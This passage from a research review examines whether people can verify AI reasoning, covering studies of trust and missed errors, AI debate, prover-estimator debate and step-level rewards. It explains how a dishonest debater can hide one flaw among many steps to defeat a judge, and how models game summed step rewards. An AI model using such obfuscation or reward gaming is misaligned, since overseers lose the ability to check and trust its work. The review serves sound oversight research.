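Nine of the ten solutions contained an error, so a student who rejected everything would have scored 90% on the verdicts. The plain-text readers must therefore have accepted at least 18% of the flawed solutions. Each student saw only one correct solution, so the experiment provides little evidence of how often people reject sound work.

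The graph may have helped because it shows which earlier results each step uses, much as PARC does for an AI verifier. But all the interactive versions also summarised the problem and added controls for moving through the steps, so the graph's links may not be why it helped. The statistics also need some caution, because the paper gives the same overall test result for verdicts, faulty steps and response times, which is almost certainly a copying error.

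### Agreement, trust and missed errors

Moral questions leave more room for a reader's own opinion. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) used 400 scenarios, each with a picture, a short text and a label marking the behaviour as acceptable or not. A model wrote a chain of reasoning for each scenario. The researchers left some chains intact and edited the others to omit an important premise or step, contradict themselves, or include an invented detail. They also paired each scenario with one verdict that matched its label and one that didn't.

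Each of 800 online workers read one chain of reasoning. They first said whether it contained a factual or logical error, then how much they agreed with the verdict, and finally whether they would trust the system to make similar judgements. They answered the last two questions on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Reasoning | Reported an error | Average agreement | Average trust | Missed the error and still agreed or trusted strongly |
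|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 | – |
| Omission | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 | 27.5% |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 | 14.5% |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 | 13.0% |

Even these detection rates may overstate how often people found the planted flaw. Participants only had to say whether there was an error, so some who said yes may have objected to something else. In reasoning with no planted flaw, 15.5% still reported an error. An omission raised that figure by only 24 percentage points, compared with 54 for a contradiction and 51 for an invented detail.

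Park and colleagues suggest that readers may have considered some omitted steps too obvious to mention. Accepting the reasoning was fairly sensible in those cases. But a reader who fills gaps automatically will also supply false premises, such as the assumption that the lamps were the shop's only cost.

People who agreed with the verdict also tended to trust the system (correlation 0.82). People who agreed more or trusted more tended to report fewer errors (correlations −0.29 and −0.45, respectively). Among people who read flawed reasoning, those who reported an error averaged 3.30 for agreement and 1.99 for trust. Those who missed it averaged 4.08 and 3.12, about the same as people who read clean reasoning.

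These correlations do not show that agreeing with a verdict makes people careless. Noticing an error is a good reason to agree less, and participants answered the question about errors first. Park and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown agreement to be the cause. The syllogism experiments are better evidence of causation because the researchers controlled how believable the conclusion was.

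People also reported errors less often when the wording was more confident. The researchers varied the wording from hedged ("might", "perhaps") through neutral to confident ("definitely", "without doubt"). People reported errors in 50.4% of hedged chains, 47.0% of neutral ones and 40.5% of confident ones, while agreement and trust hardly changed. These percentages appear to include error-free chains, so part of the drop could reflect fewer false alarms. However, the effect was largest for omissions, where people were already missing most of the errors.

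Omissions were also the hardest errors for six AI models that judged the same reasoning. The models caught 30% to 68% of omissions, 70% to 94% of contradictions and 50% to 88% of invented details. In a comparison of prompts, describing the possible types of error raised detection of omissions from 31% to 79%, while false alarms stayed at 20% of clean chains. With a prompt aimed at omissions, the models caught 90% of them but also flagged half of the clean chains. Park and colleagues did not test whether similar instructions would help people.

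### Do explanations help people tell right answers from wrong ones?

An explanation can be useful even if readers miss some of its errors, provided it leads them to accept right answers and reject wrong ones. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, propose a way to measure this, which they call *error verifiability*. A rater first judges whether an answer is correct without seeing any explanation. A rater then judges it with the explanation. The researchers sort the answers into four groups and calculate the share of correct judgements with the explanation in each:

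- v₁: the answer is right, and the rater accepted it without the explanation.
- v₂: the answer is right, but the rater rejected it without the explanation.
- v₃: the answer is wrong, and the rater rejected it without the explanation.
- v₄: the answer is wrong, but the rater accepted it without the explanation.

The score is the average, (v₁ + v₂ + v₃ + v₄)/4. Suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly and a rater accepts every explained answer. The rater is right 90% of the time. But v₁ and v₂ are 1 while v₃ and v₄ are 0, so the score is 0.5, the same as for random guessing.

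In a small study, 19 undergraduates each judged eight answers to competition-style mathematics problems without explanations and eight with them. They were right 83.6% of the time without explanations and 80.9% with them, a difference of about four judgements out of 152, which doesn't show that explanations did harm. But the explanations didn't visibly help these students, who could already judge most of the answers. Three AI raters that answered without first reasoning did improve with explanations, from 55.0% to 84.8%.

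Zhu and colleagues then used AI raters to compare explanations from seven models on five sets of questions. The most accurate models tended to have the lowest verifiability scores, mainly because raters accepted more of their wrong answers. During training, one small model's accuracy on primary-school problems rose by 56 points while its verifiability changed little. One stage, which trained the model on preferences between responses, lowered v₄ from 0.717 to 0.602.

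More capable models may write more convincing explanations for wrong answers, as Zhu and colleagues argue. Or accurate models may be wrong mostly on hard questions, where any explanation would be difficult to check. The four groups account for difficulty only roughly. The result also depends on AI raters, whose judgements agreed only moderately with the students' (0.50, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

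### False trust

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, studied people who could follow an explanation but usually couldn't solve the problem themselves. They recruited high-school graduates and showed them problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Each person judged eight answers by the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, four of them wrong, and earned a small bonus for every correct judgement.

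One group of 25 people saw only the model's answers. Four more groups of 25 also saw, respectively, the model's full reasoning, a summary of that reasoning, an argument that the answer was right, and arguments for and against the answer. *False trust* is the share of a person's accepted answers that were wrong.

| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust | Judgements correct |
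|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% | 53.8% |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% | 60.4% |
| Summary of reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% | 56.2% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% | 60.4% |

On Palod and colleagues' own measure, false trust was highest when people saw no explanation, which doesn't support their conclusion that reasoning and one-sided explanations increase it. The full reasoning didn't change how often people accepted wrong answers, and it made them accept right ones more often. Only the one-sided argument made people accept more wrong answers, and only by about four points.

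The group shown arguments for both sides had the lowest false trust and accepted wrong answers least often. Each group made about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so the seven-point gap between this group and the answer-only group could easily be chance. People who said they had no idea how to solve a problem did slightly better with the full reasoning than with arguments for both sides (58.9% against 56.7%).

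Whether people found the reasoning helpful was a poor guide to whether the answer was correct. When they called the full reasoning helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers and judged 55.8% correctly. When they called it unhelpful, they accepted 35.6% and judged 66.7% correctly. Palod and colleagues note that most of the answers whose reasoning was rated unhelpful were wrong, so disliking the reasoning often led people to the right verdict.

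### Confirmation bias in oversight

Half the answers in that experiment were wrong. Real overseers may expect an AI system to be right most of the time, which gives them a reason to defer to it. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied this situation in *Confirmation bias*, using questions on law, medicine and the artificial language Lojban. Participants knew that the model was usually but not always right.

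In the first of two studies, 192 people answered four questions each, first alone and then after talking to an older OpenAI model. The model's original answer, given before the study, was right for three of the four. Half the participants also read arguments for both possible answers before the conversation. People were right 71% of the time after the conversation, below the 75% they would have scored by always following the model's original answer.

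Reading both arguments produced no significant overall benefit, but it did make people more cautious. On average, they multiplied the odds they gave to the model's answer by about 2.9, compared with 5.0 for people who had not read the arguments. They were also right more often when the model was wrong, although the researchers had not planned this comparison. Their stated probabilities were slightly less accurate overall, which makes sense because deferring to the model worked three-quarters of the time.

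Participants reached the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases where the model's original answer was wrong. In 20 of these, the model supported the right answer during the conversation. In another 40, people drew contradictory statements out of the model or worked out the answer by questioning it in several ways. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions would not work against a model whose false claims were consistent.

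The second study gave people more time and better resources. Each of 106 freelancers answered 48 questions. For each question, they read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, then did about 20 minutes of online research. Half of them also received a list of points to check, written by the same model. Accuracy was 73% with the list and 74% without it. Experts considered only about 40% of the points likely to be useful.

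After the research, participants were more confident in the model's answers, even when they were wrong. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people became surer of the whole answer whenever they confirmed any claim in it. For example, someone might look up the Lojban word for "cry", find that the model had translated it correctly, and become more confident in its translation of the whole sentence. A little extra confidence may be justified, because a confirmed claim can be weak evidence for the answer, but the unchecked claims remain as doubtful as before.

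A separate group of ten people did the research without seeing any AI answers and also scored 73%. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people in the main study, while another two scored 50% and 58%. The group is too small to show that seeing the model's answer holds good researchers back, but the result is a reason to test whether it does.

### What helped

Arguments for both sides seem to help most when the model is wrong, so they are more valuable for questions on which the model often fails than for those where deferring to it already works well. Debates between models, covered in the next section, develop the same idea.

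Outside information can also help. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people factual questions that most people get wrong. An AI answer came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither. The table shows how often people's final answers matched the AI's.

| What came with the answer | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers |
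|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations raised people's agreement with both right and wrong answers. Sources raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones, even though 189 of the 308 people never opened a link. Adding an explanation to answers that had sources raised agreement with wrong answers from 68.2% to 76.9%, undoing most of the reduction from sources.

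Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, the conclusion was that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but the populations given were 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is about half. A reader who accepts both figures can use them to reject the conclusion. People still agreed with the wrong answer 69.7% of the time when the explanation was inconsistent, compared with 83.3% when it was consistent, though this comparison rests on only three questions.

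Zhu and colleagues tried to make such inconsistencies easier to see. In one method, a model compares an explanation with several other responses to the same question, then rewrites it to point out where they disagree. This raised verifiability by 0.024 to 0.083 on mathematics problems, but had no consistent effect on factual questions. For those, a stronger model had to check each claim and mark the false ones. This raised verifiability by 0.026 to 0.086, but an overseer with such a reliable fact-checker could also ask it for the answer.

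Clearer or simpler wording had mixed effects on harder mathematics and lowered verifiability by up to 0.080 on primary-school problems. Making the least confident explanations sound uncertain typically brought gains below 0.02, partly because the models often failed to detect their own mistakes. These results come from AI raters reading reworded text, so they don't contradict the benefit Zhou and colleagues found when students could follow the reasoning in a graph.

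### Can people credit each step separately?

Most of these experiments measure whether people accept an answer or notice any error, not whether they can still credit the sound steps. Someone who rejects the lamp argument because £350 is wrong, and also rejects its correct cost and sales figures, would count as a success on both measures.

A few projects went further and had people assess individual parts of the reasoning. Zhou and colleagues had students name the faulty step, but not judge the others. The experts in *FindTheFlaws* labelled single sentences accurately, but only in their own fields and on sentences other experts had already agreed about. In *Investigating the Shortcomings of LLMs in Step-by-Step Legal Reasoning* (2025), people marked errors in the premises and conclusions of legal reasoning written by models, but the purpose was to score the models.

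*When the Chain Breaks* (2026) presents a display designed to separate good steps from bad ones. It marks faulty steps in red, explains what is wrong with them, and draws arcs to the later steps they affect. A reader could use it to keep the unaffected steps, but would depend on the marks and arcs being accurate.

Ought's participants judged single steps without seeing the rest of the argument, so the rest could not influence them. None of these experiments asked people to credit the sound steps of a complete, misleading argument and then measured whether doing so made them more likely to believe its conclusion.

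## What if nobody can find the wrong step?

In some of those experiments, people read arguments for both sides but had to find the mistakes themselves. *Debate* gives that job to a second AI system. Two systems argue before a judge, each tries to expose mistakes in the other's case, and the winner earns a reward. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed it in 2018 as a way to train AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge directly.

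### How debate works

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes a simple version:

1. One system writes out its whole argument.
2. Its opponent points to one step and says that it is wrong.
3. The judge checks only that step. If the step is sound, the system that wrote the argument wins. Otherwise, the opponent wins.

In the lamp argument, the opponent would point to "40 − 30 = 20", and the judge would only have to check that subtraction. The judge would have no more work if the argument had 6,000 steps, whereas factored evaluation needs someone to check every step.

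An opponent can also object to what an argument leaves out. Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, ran debates between people and found that a dishonest debater could make several true claims that were misleading together. They therefore let the honest debater choose, in each round, to argue about which answer the claims supported. In the lamp argument, an opponent who has seen the bill could use this option to point out the omitted £300 for delivery.

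A successful challenge defeats an argument, but the conclusion may still be true. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) describes the difficulty this causes for a judge who must decide whether a final answer is right. After spotting a flaw, the judge may have to solve the problem alone, which removes some of the benefit of debate. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, found that debate helped more than one-sided advice only when the judge's ability was above a certain level.

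For many hard questions, an argument broken into steps that a person could check would be too long to write out. In *recursive debate*, a system splits its main claim into a few subclaims. The opponent picks one, the system splits that one, and so on until they reach a claim that the judge can check. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a large change to a computer program. The opponent objects to one function, then to the library that the function calls, and finally to the version of that library. The judge only has to look up which version is in use. If every claim splits into ten and there are six rounds, the full argument ends in a million small claims, of which the judge checks one.

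All of this depends on the opponent knowing which subclaim to pick.

### One flaw in a hundred steps

Suppose one step in a 100-step argument is wrong. Both debaters know that the conclusion is false, but neither knows which step is wrong. For example, someone who has seen a shop's bank statement may know that a 100-line calculation of its profit is wrong without knowing which line contains the mistake.

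As far as anyone can tell, each step is 99% likely to be sound, so a judge who looks at any one step will accept it and will almost always be right. The honest debater can say only that there is a wrong step somewhere. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that an opponent who can't find the wrong step can do no better than guess, and here a guess would be wrong 99 times in 100.

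Barnes and Christiano call this the *obfuscated arguments problem*. The mistake may be obvious once someone points it out, but nobody can find it without checking most of the steps. Under the usual rules, a debater who fails to identify a flaw in the other's case loses. A dishonest debater can therefore use an obfuscated argument to force a draw, according to *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025).

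The original post illustrates the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number made by multiplying two large secret primes. The honest debater says that the number has smaller prime factors. As evidence, the debater uses a test that can detect this without finding the factors, along with a proof that the test is reliable. The dishonest debater says that the number has no smaller factors, picks some number X, and argues:

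1. RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X.
2. RSA-2048 has no smaller prime factor above X.

At least one of these claims is false, but the honest debater can't say which. A debater who could always tell which range contained a factor could find the factor by halving the range about a thousand times. That would break encryption that relies on such numbers being hard to factor.

Barnes and Christiano also describe a way to build obfuscated arguments. To argue for a false conclusion F, the debater picks a claim A that is as likely to be true as false, then says "A is true" and "if A is true, F is true". Exactly one of these statements is false. It is the first if A is false, and the second if A is true, because F is false. The debater then defends each statement the same way, with a new uncertain claim each time. Every round doubles the number of statements, but only one of them is ever false.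 After seven rounds there are 128 statements, each 99.2% likely to be true.

### Why sound arguments look the same

A dishonest debater can make the same complaint about a sound argument: "One of these 100 steps is wrong, but I don't know which." Whether the argument is sound or flawed, the judge sees one debater say that it can be trusted and the other say that it contains a mistake somewhere. Every step the judge checks in the sound argument will be right, and so will nearly every step in the flawed one.

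Suppose half the 100-step arguments that reach a judge are sound and the rest have one hidden flaw. The table shows how confident the judge should be that an argument is sound after checking some of its steps at random and finding no mistake.

| Steps checked | Chance that the argument is sound |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 10 | 53% |
| 50 | 67% |
| 90 | 91% |

A judge with time to check 90 of the 100 steps hardly needs a debate.

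Sometimes the judge can use other clues. Barnes and Christiano don't expect RSA-2048 itself to cause trouble, because the two arguments look so different. The honest debater could explain that a mistake in a short proof would be fairly easy to find, while a factor of a 617-digit number would not. A failed search is therefore good evidence that the proof is correct, but not that the number has no factors.

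Barnes and Christiano found no such clue in their debates about physics problems, which involved icebergs, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. They could build obfuscated arguments for every question they were studying, and saw no easy way to find the flaw without reading every claim. The honest arguments were long too, and two of them had about 30 claims each before they were half complete. To favour the honest answer, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a single claim, which they thought was probably too much to ask.

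An overseer could refuse to believe any long argument that might contain a hidden flaw. This would keep the overseer from being misled, but it would also mean rejecting many sound arguments.

### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues try to reject obfuscated arguments while still accepting many honest ones. They give the two systems different jobs. The *prover* defends an answer. The *estimator* doesn't have to find a flaw, and only says how likely each claim is to be true. The debate runs as follows:

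1. The prover says whether the main claim is true, and the estimator gives the probability that it is.
2. The prover says whether this probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into subclaims.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another. Together these imply a new probability for the claim.
4. If the new probability differs from the old one in the direction that the prover named, the prover gains. If it differs in the opposite direction, the prover loses.
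5. The prover picks the subclaim whose probability it thinks is most wrong. The debate then repeats from step 2 with that subclaim.
6. In the last round, a human judge decides whether the remaining claim is true, and this verdict replaces the new probability.

The estimator loses whatever the prover gains. The prover's average payoff in a round is

weight × direction × (new probability − old probability),

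where the direction is 1 for "too low", −1 for "too high" and 0 for "about right". Suppose the estimator first gives a claim 90%, but its probabilities for the subclaims imply only 60%. A prover who said "too high" gains 0.3 times the weight. The weights grow from round to round, so that an estimator who lies early loses more when the lie comes out than it gained. The prover also gets a small opening reward, which is larger when the estimator thinks that the prover's answer is likely to be right.

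Now suppose the prover presents the flawed argument with 100 steps. The estimator can say that the conclusion has no chance of being true, that exactly one step is false, and that each step is 99% likely to be true. These probabilities are consistent with one another, so the prover gains nothing from the split. The prover then picks a step and says that 99% is too low. If the step is true, the prover gains 0.01, and if it is false, the prover loses 0.99. The average payoff is

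0.99 × 0.01 − 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.

A prover who knew which step was false could gain by picking it, but when neither the prover nor the estimator can find the flaw, the estimator wins.

### What the proofs guarantee

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove one guarantee for honest provers and one against dishonest provers. Let d be the number of times the debate splits a claim, and let ρ (rho) be a limit on how sensitive a conclusion may be to errors in its subclaims.

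- An honest prover earns an average of at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ against any estimator, provided that it can answer every subclaim and its argument is stable.
- For any prover, there is an estimator that limits the prover's average payoff to about the share of questions it answers correctly, multiplied by 1/ρᵈ⁺¹. This estimator needs computing power comparable to the prover's.

A prover that answers 60% of questions correctly can therefore earn little more than 60% of what an honest prover is sure to earn. So training should lead the prover to answer nearly all questions correctly, if the estimator always learns the best reply and honest provers have stable arguments for nearly all questions.

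An unstable argument may cause an honest prover to lose, but it doesn't help a dishonest one win, because the guarantee against dishonest provers doesn't depend on stability.

The guarantee against dishonest provers is an average over many questions, so the judge can still be wrong about a particular one. The proof shows only that a good estimator exists, but the procedure that constructs it uses the true answers, which nobody has for the questions debate is meant to settle. The limit on the estimator's computing power includes a factor of 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of subclaims in each split, so the factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten. The first version of the paper had an error in its main theorem, which the July 2026 version corrects with a new definition of stability.

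### Stable and unstable arguments

Suppose each subclaim in an argument has at most an ε chance of being wrong. The argument is *ρ-stable* if these errors then have at most a ρ × ε chance of changing its conclusion, however the errors are related.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a claim that most studies of a drug found it effective. Suppose 40 of 60 studies support the drug. It loses its majority only if at least 10 of those 40 are wrong. If each has a 1% chance of being wrong, an average of 0.4 will be wrong. The chance that 10 or more are wrong is then at most 4%, even if the errors always occur in groups, so this argument is stable with ρ = 4.

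An argument that needs all 100 of its steps is much less stable. If each step has a 1% chance of being wrong and no two are ever wrong together, the argument always contains a mistake, so ρ is 100. Adams and Levine's rule, which adds up the uncertainties of the premises, has the same worst case. A majority can be unstable too. If 50 of 99 studies support a drug, one bad study can change the result, so ρ is 50.

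An honest prover can earn less with an unstable argument. Suppose the rules are set for ρ = 4 and the prover presents a sound argument of 100 necessary steps in a single split. An honest estimator would leave the prover with 1/16, or about 0.06. But a dishonest estimator can say, as before, that the conclusion is certainly false and that each step is 99% likely to be true. The prover then gets no opening reward and gains only 0.01 at the end, when the judge confirms the step it picked. This is less than a fifth of what a stable argument for a true conclusion would guarantee.

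This is a serious restriction because a long mathematical proof usually needs every step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using computer-checked proofs for the mathematical parts of an argument and prover-estimator debate for claims that rest on many uncertain pieces of evidence.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) later introduced a simpler method for the same kind of argument. One system splits the claim into subclaims and says which are true. Its opponent wins immediately by showing that the conclusion is too sensitive to errors in the subclaims. Otherwise, the opponent picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities calculated from the structure of the argument. In the drug example, a false conclusion means that at least 10 of the 40 supporting studies are wrong, so a random pick from the 40 finds a wrong one at least a quarter of the time. Repeating the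 debate makes the opponent likely to catch the lie. This guarantee holds for every individual question, unlike the one for prover-estimator debate. The opponent also doesn't have to learn a reply to a particular dishonest strategy.

Li and colleagues also prove that no method can do much better if judgements on the steps are its only source of information about them. By their formula, a checker may need to ask about 80 of the steps in an argument with 100 separate, necessary steps to be right about it at least 90% of the time. Better debate rules alone will therefore not solve the original problem. A checker would need other information, such as where mistakes in this kind of argument tend to occur.

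### A first test with reinforcement learning

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) made the first attempt to train language models with prover-estimator debate. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many responses and learns from rewards. The tasks were multiple-choice questions from QuALITY about passages that are often several thousand words long. In each debate, the prover argued that a particular answer was correct.

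Both systems began as copies of a small Llama model with one billion parameters (adjustable numbers). Larger AI models replaced the human judge. The estimator learned from the squared difference between its probabilities and the judge's verdicts, and the prover learned from rewards based on the same verdicts. Training lasted up to 100 rounds. The researchers updated the estimator every round and the prover every fifth round, so that the estimator could adapt to the prover.

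Neither system clearly improved. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, the prover's average reward was mostly negative, and the prover's behaviour hardly differed from the original model's. Models with three and eight billion parameters didn't clearly learn either. In a sample debate from the three-billion-parameter model, the subclaims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support, and the estimator gave probabilities close to 50% throughout.

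Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the protocol's incentives and what the models can learn from their rewards. In their account, poor subclaims made the judge's verdicts unreliable, so the estimator learned from bad data and the prover had little to gain by changing. They suggest making the judge's verdicts reliable first, then training the estimator alone on clear subclaims, and only later training the two systems together.

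Guan and Hou describe the failure as structural and not just a result of small models, but their experiment can't separate the two explanations, because a model that can't split a claim sensibly will struggle under any debate rules. The debates were also short, and training the eight-billion-parameter model for 120 rounds took four days. The estimator learned directly from the judge's verdicts instead of the payoffs in the theory, so the experiment didn't test the protocol exactly. It also didn't include arguments with deliberately hidden flaws. The results show that the protocol is hard to train, but not whether it can defeat obfuscated arguments.

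Another form of debate training has had better results. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, models worked on mathematics problems with known answers. When a single model trained on a judge's rewards, the rewards kept rising but its accuracy soon peaked and fell, a problem that debate reduced.

### How common are obfuscated arguments?

Barnes and Christiano expect the problem to matter because experts can have good reason to be 90% sure of many answers without being able to prove them to a layperson in small steps. Their confidence may come from experience. A step-by-step argument for the same answer may be long and unfamiliar even to them, so their instincts are little help in finding a mistake in the argument. AI models also learn many things from patterns in data. For example, a model that has learned a language from untranslated text may interpret a sentence correctly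 without having an argument that a person could check.

There are also reasons to think such arguments are rare. In a reply to Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, Barnes accepted that the recipe for building them may not work for every false claim. The recipe requires claims that neither debater can assess, and debaters who know a subject well may be able to assess most of the relevant ones. Barnes also accepted that the honest debaters in the physics experiments may have used the wrong tactics, and could have relied more on independent lines of evidence. Brown-Cohen and Irving argue that a claim with enough independent evidence has a stable argument, though they doubt that a judge can always tell whether the evidence is independent.

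A commenter on *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* adds that a dishonest debater has to spread the doubt over many steps, which is easy with prime factors but may be hard elsewhere. A false translation, for instance, might soon contradict itself. According to a reply, weaker forms of obfuscation are common, as when a system asked for the best option gives one that more work could improve on. An opponent with more computing power can often expose this by finding a better option.

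Researchers also disagree about how much prover-estimator debate should change people's view of the problem. Barnes praised the mathematics but didn't think it should change anyone's view greatly, because it doesn't solve the examples in the original post. A judge could always avoid being misled by ignoring suspicious arguments, and the hard part was accepting the honest ones. Jacob Pfau, a co-author of the safety case sketch, asked whether the result should matter more to people who hadn't realised that the problem affects only whether judges accept honest arguments. Irving agreed with Barnes and added that later experiments on debate and similar methods had been too weak to detect the problem.

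Nobody has measured how often obfuscated arguments arise. The best evidence is still the 2020 debates, which covered a few physics questions and involved a team looking for weaknesses in debate. They show that people can build such arguments, but not that AI systems would usually learn to.

Barnes would like to see experiments with well-trained judges in which debate has to produce the right answer almost every time, not just do better than some alternative. This standard is sensible because a method could improve the average result and still fail whenever a debater hides a flaw. Pfau suggests asking whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another, with only the debaters able to see the textbook's proof. A dishonest debater could offer a different proof that is correct throughout. The judge would then have to decide which proof a textbook would be more likely to use, and it is unclear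 what independent evidence could settle that.

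## What do models learn when they are rewarded for correct steps?

Prover-estimator debate has yet to work in training. Developers more often use a simpler method, in which a step-level verifier scores each step of a model's solution and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring steps more likely. The model may learn to reason better, but it may also learn to write whatever the verifier scores highly. What it learns depends largely on how developers turn the scores into rewards.

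### Final answers or steps?

Uesato and colleagues made the first thorough comparison of process and outcome supervision in 2022, using primary-school word problems. They trained one model to imitate solutions written by people, which is a form of process supervision, and rewarded another only for right final answers. When each model gave its most common answer from 96 attempts, the error rates were almost the same, at 22.3% for the imitation model and 23.5% for the outcome-trained model. But among solutions with right answers, 11.4% of the imitation model's contained a mistake, compared with 19.8% of the outcome-trained model's. For example, one of the outcome-trained model's solutions includes "there are 2 days in a day" but reaches the right number of face masks. The percentages of solutions with mistakes are rough because the annotators often disagreed.

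Models also learned sound reasoning without step labels. Uesato and colleagues trained a verifier to predict whether a solution's final answer would be right. Its predictions agreed with human labels of the steps 85% of the time, but with the outcome labels it had learned from only 77% of the time. When they used its predictions as rewards, mistakes in solutions with right answers fell to 5.5%. They suspect that recognising a correct step is easier for a model than working out the answer. They also warn that the result may be specific to mathematics, where wrong steps rarely lead to right answers.

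In 2023, Lightman and colleagues found a clearer advantage for process supervision on harder problems. Their process-supervised verifier picked a correct answer for 78.2% of competition problems when choosing among 1,860 solutions per problem. On recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions per question, it scored 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for an outcome-supervised verifier and 61.3% for a majority vote. The two verifiers were trained on different solutions, but process supervision also did better in a smaller experiment that used the same solutions for both. Uesato and colleagues reported in 2022 that outcome supervision needed far less labelling, a few tokens per question instead of hundreds, although Lightman and colleagues describe that study as showing that process supervision needs less data.

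Lightman and colleagues showed that step labels make a verifier better at choosing among solutions. They never trained the model that wrote the solutions on the verifier's step scores, so they left open what a model would learn from those scores.

Many developers have since gone back to rewarding final answers, which a program can check easily. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) reports that the developers of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 listed process reward models among their unsuccessful attempts. But right answers can come from bad reasoning. *Right Is Not Enough* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) examined solutions to 146 competition problems by DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, both trained on final answers. The answers were right in 80.1% of the solutions, but graduate students in mathematics judged the reasoning sound in only 39.7%. On problems from the International Mathematical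 Olympiad, none of the 13 right answers had sound reasoning. The study included no models trained on steps, so it can't show that training on final answers caused the flaws.

Step labels have become cheaper. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes a shift from human labels to automatic ones, and then to labels from formal verification tools. It also notes that a verifier trained on such labels is still a model, whose mistakes another model can learn to exploit.

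### Adding up scores or taking the lowest

Reinforcement learning makes each step of an attempt more or less likely according to its *return*, a measure of how well the attempt went from that step on. The usual return of step t in an attempt with n steps adds up the rewards that are still to come:

rₜ + rₜ₊₁ + … + rₙ.

Suppose a verifier gives each sound step 0.9 and a fatally wrong step 0.1. The table compares four ways of combining an argument's step scores.

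| Argument | Sum | Average | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 sound steps | 3.6 | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.9 |
| 12 steps, one fatally wrong | 10.0 | 0.83 | 0.03 | 0.1 |
| 12 sound steps | 10.8 | 0.90 | 0.28 | 0.9 |

If the reward is the sum of the step scores, the long flawed argument gets almost three times as much as the short sound one, and a model can raise its reward by adding trivial true statements. Negative scores for mistakes help only a little, because the flawed argument would still total 9.0 if its fatal step scored −0.9. If the reward is the lowest step score, the flawed argument gets 0.1 however many good steps it contains, and adding trivial statements doesn't raise the reward. Multiplying the scores also gives the flawed argument a low reward, but it penalises sound arguments for being long.

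Whether step scores are combined by taking their product or their minimum makes little difference when choosing among finished solutions. Lightman and colleagues got 78.2% with the product and 77.6% with the minimum. The rule matters more in training because the model adapts to it.

Cheng and colleagues give an example from a training run. The first three steps of a nine-step solution only planned the work, and the other six attempted it, with several mistakes. Adding up the scores gave the planning steps returns of 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82, and all six solution steps negative returns. A model trained on these returns learns to plan without ever solving anything.

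They instead define a step's return as the lowest score from that step to the end, and as zero for any step after the worst one. To approximate this, they multiply each score r by a weight proportional to e^(−r/T) and add the results as usual. When T is small, almost all the weight falls on the worst step. In the nine-step example, even a mild version of this weighting made every return slightly negative, with the lowest at the first mistake.

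Cheng and colleagues trained three models on about 8,000 mathematics problems. When they summed the step scores, training collapsed after 25 rounds for the model they examined most closely, and by round 80 its average test score was around 30%, down from 39.5% at the start. When they used the minimum step score instead, training stayed stable for over 200 rounds. The table shows average percentage scores on five tests, and all the results that involved step scores used the minimum.

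| Model | Before training | Step scores only | Final answers only | Step scores, plus answers to 10% of problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 45.6 | 43.8 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 49.3 | 48.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.3 | 40.6 | 43.3 |

Training on step scores alone worked about as well as training on final answers alone, and on one test it took about 30% of the training time. The evidence that combining the two works better is weaker than it looks. Most of the lead behind the combined method's 53.3% comes from one test, AMC23, where it scored 82.5% and the other two methods scored 60%. Scores on AMC23 change in increments of 2.5 points, which suggests that it has 40 problems and that the gap is about nine problems. Averaged over the other four tests, the three methods are within a point of one another.

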